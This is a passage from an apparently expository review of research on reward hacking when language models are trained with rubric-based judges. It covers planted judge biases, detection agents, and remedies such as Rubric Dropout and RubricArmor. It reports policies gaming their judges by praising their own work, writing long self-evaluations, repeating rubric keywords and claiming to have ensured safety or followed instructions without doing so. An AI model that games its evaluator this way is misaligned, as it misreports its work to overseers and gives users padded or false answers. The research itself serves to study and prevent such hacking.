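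The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer can go wrong. A reply to the patient could meet all four criteria in the example rubric and lose no points for adding a false claim about antacids.

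Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so much of the increase in errors may come from longer responses making more claims. These are correlations, and no run changed the balance of the rubric to test whether that balance caused the decline.

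### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while true quality stalls or falls.

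To observe this directly, they planted a known bias. One judge scored each response normally, and another checked for a chosen feature. The policy's reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response had the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction following and on medical conversations. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the gap between the biased and clean rewards had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

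Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. When it started depended on whether the feature already tended to accompany good responses, which the researchers measured with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that responses with good clean scores were more likely than others to have the feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
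| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversations | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, features with higher ratios began to increase rapidly sooner, probably because ordinary training on good responses also made them more common, which gave the policy more chances to encounter the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern would help explain why models so often exploit length and formatting, since good answers are often detailed and well organised.

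Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When simply prompted to, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. Format was also the only feature that spread slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly affected this speed.

The planted biases reduced real performance. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat responses, some of the hacked policies scored about as well as the original model. The researchers suggest that this evaluator may also reward some of the features the planted biases reward.

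They also built an agent to find hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and biased scores, but not the clean scores. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for the best general coding agent. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking with one planted bias, so these results do not show how often the agent raises false alarms or how well it separates several biases.

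### Better judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge during training is the remedy with the clearest support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it greatly reduced false credit. It also cut the loss of overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a stronger judge can be much more expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

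Such checks can still tell a developer when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses $y$, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving midway through training, although the reward kept rising. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. $\Delta$ can show when the policy stops getting better at meeting the rubric, but not when the rubric is incomplete.

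### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout makes shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step. The rewards for all responses to a prompt use the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The judge already grades each response on the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Suppose a response owes its lead over the group to a few criteria. If dropout removes each criterion with probability $f$, the lead before normalisation shrinks on average by a factor of $1-f$ and has a variance of

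$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's verdict on it and the group's average. Take a lead of 4 points and $f = 0.5$. The average lead is then 2, but the standard deviation is 2 if the lead comes from one criterion and only 1 if it comes equally from four. Responses that are better in several ways therefore give the policy a steadier signal than responses that exploit one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

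The next table shows Claude's average score for the responses between steps 400 and 600, after hacking had begun.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
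| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the training of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, the second run averaged 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where they tried it.

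Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the best score. Claude's score for the largest science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50% dropout, then fell by 21.5 and 16.4 points respectively. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't check the model often or needs to keep training for other reasons.

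Near-duplicate criteria make independent dropout less effective. If two criteria both require a reply to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, independent 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the reported comparisons. However, the largest difference comes from the medical setting, where the comparison was repeated and independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

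Yang and colleagues also tested a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. When the model has just begun to exploit a criterion, only some responses do so, and that criterion also separates them. POW3R may therefore strengthen the shortcut. This would be a drawback of its faster learning, but the evidence is one run with a simplified implementation.

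### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding and fixing loopholes in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. One language model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious flaw. For a question about the capital of France, the response might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the flaw matters, and another model revises the rubric to penalize it. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

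The resulting rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible flaws (71.7%) or wrote responses without deliberate flaws (72.8%), instead of writing a deliberately flawed response.

Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also performed somewhat better. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the initial rubrics, 22.8% with those from *Chasing the Tail* and 24.3% with RubricArmor's. With Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor led the next-best method by only 0.3 points. The researchers call these results indirect evidence against reward hacking, since good results after adjusting for length suggest that the policy did not simply write more. A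 direct test would track the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge.

The extra model calls are made once, before training, and the number of criteria hardly grows, so each judgment during training takes about as much compute as before. The protection covers only flaws that the attacker can find and the quality judge can detect.

### Penalising faults and unnecessary length

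One remedy for rubrics that reward content too readily is to add criteria that penalise faults. Mahmoud and colleagues propose this but did not test it. They note that He and colleagues suggested such criteria in *AdvancedIF* after models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. Another common trick, according to Shan and Shao, is to repeat a rubric's keywords, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety without doing so. Fixed penalties can catch these tricks, but developers must add more as the policy finds new tricks.

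Reflection trained Beam on tasks that sometimes required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. To correct this, Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalised withholding content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering or refusing without good reason. Reflection weighted each penalty by how often human labels confirmed the grader's findings, then multiplied the preference reward by the weighted penalties. Needless questions became less common, but Reflection did not report by how much.

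Using both graders makes sense because a penalty for saying too much can encourage the policy to say too little. A length penalty carries the same risk. Beam's reward included a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer to offset its judge's bias toward longer responses, but Reflection did not report a run without it. SERL provides a more direct test because its summaries grew much longer without a length rule. This shows that such a rule can control length, but not that it removes other exploits.

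Changing what the judge rewards can also reduce exploitation. To train Beam to admit uncertainty, Reflection first used five reward levels that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection replaced the scale with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and had the judge treat hedged answers as declining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the policy has more than a 50% chance of being right. During training, confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same.

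None of these checks can find a fault that every automated judge misses. Reflection therefore regards fresh human judgments of the current policy's responses as its main defence. Each round of Beam's human labelling required at least 1,000 judgments. A set of that size is practical for checking and recalibrating a judge, but far too small to supply the training rewards.

### Are comparisons safer?

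Pairwise judges don't need a consistent scoring scale, but they still have biases. Soumik measured the preference for markdown in pairwise verdicts, and Beam's first helpfulness run collapsed even though its reward came from comparisons. Policies trained with Rubric-ARM, another pairwise judge, learned to claim that they had followed the instructions.

Some results suggest that comparisons may sometimes be harder to exploit, but they do not isolate the format as the cause. Writing-Zero's policy praised its own work much less than one trained with a learned reward model, though the runs differed in more than the format. When a different judge scored the policies in *Tournament-GRPO*, those trained on comparisons also did much better than the one trained with GRPO on rubric scores. But GDPO, which also used separate rubric scores, came close to the all-pairs policy under that judge, so how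 the scores were combined may explain much of the difference.

In both formats, z-score normalisation can enlarge a small preference for style once the responses no longer differ much in quality, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Removing this division improved chat results in the earlier experiment with a learned reward model, but that experiment measured only final quality and did not track the growth of hacking. Yang and colleagues kept the division in all their runs, so their experiments cannot show whether removing it would have delayed the decline.
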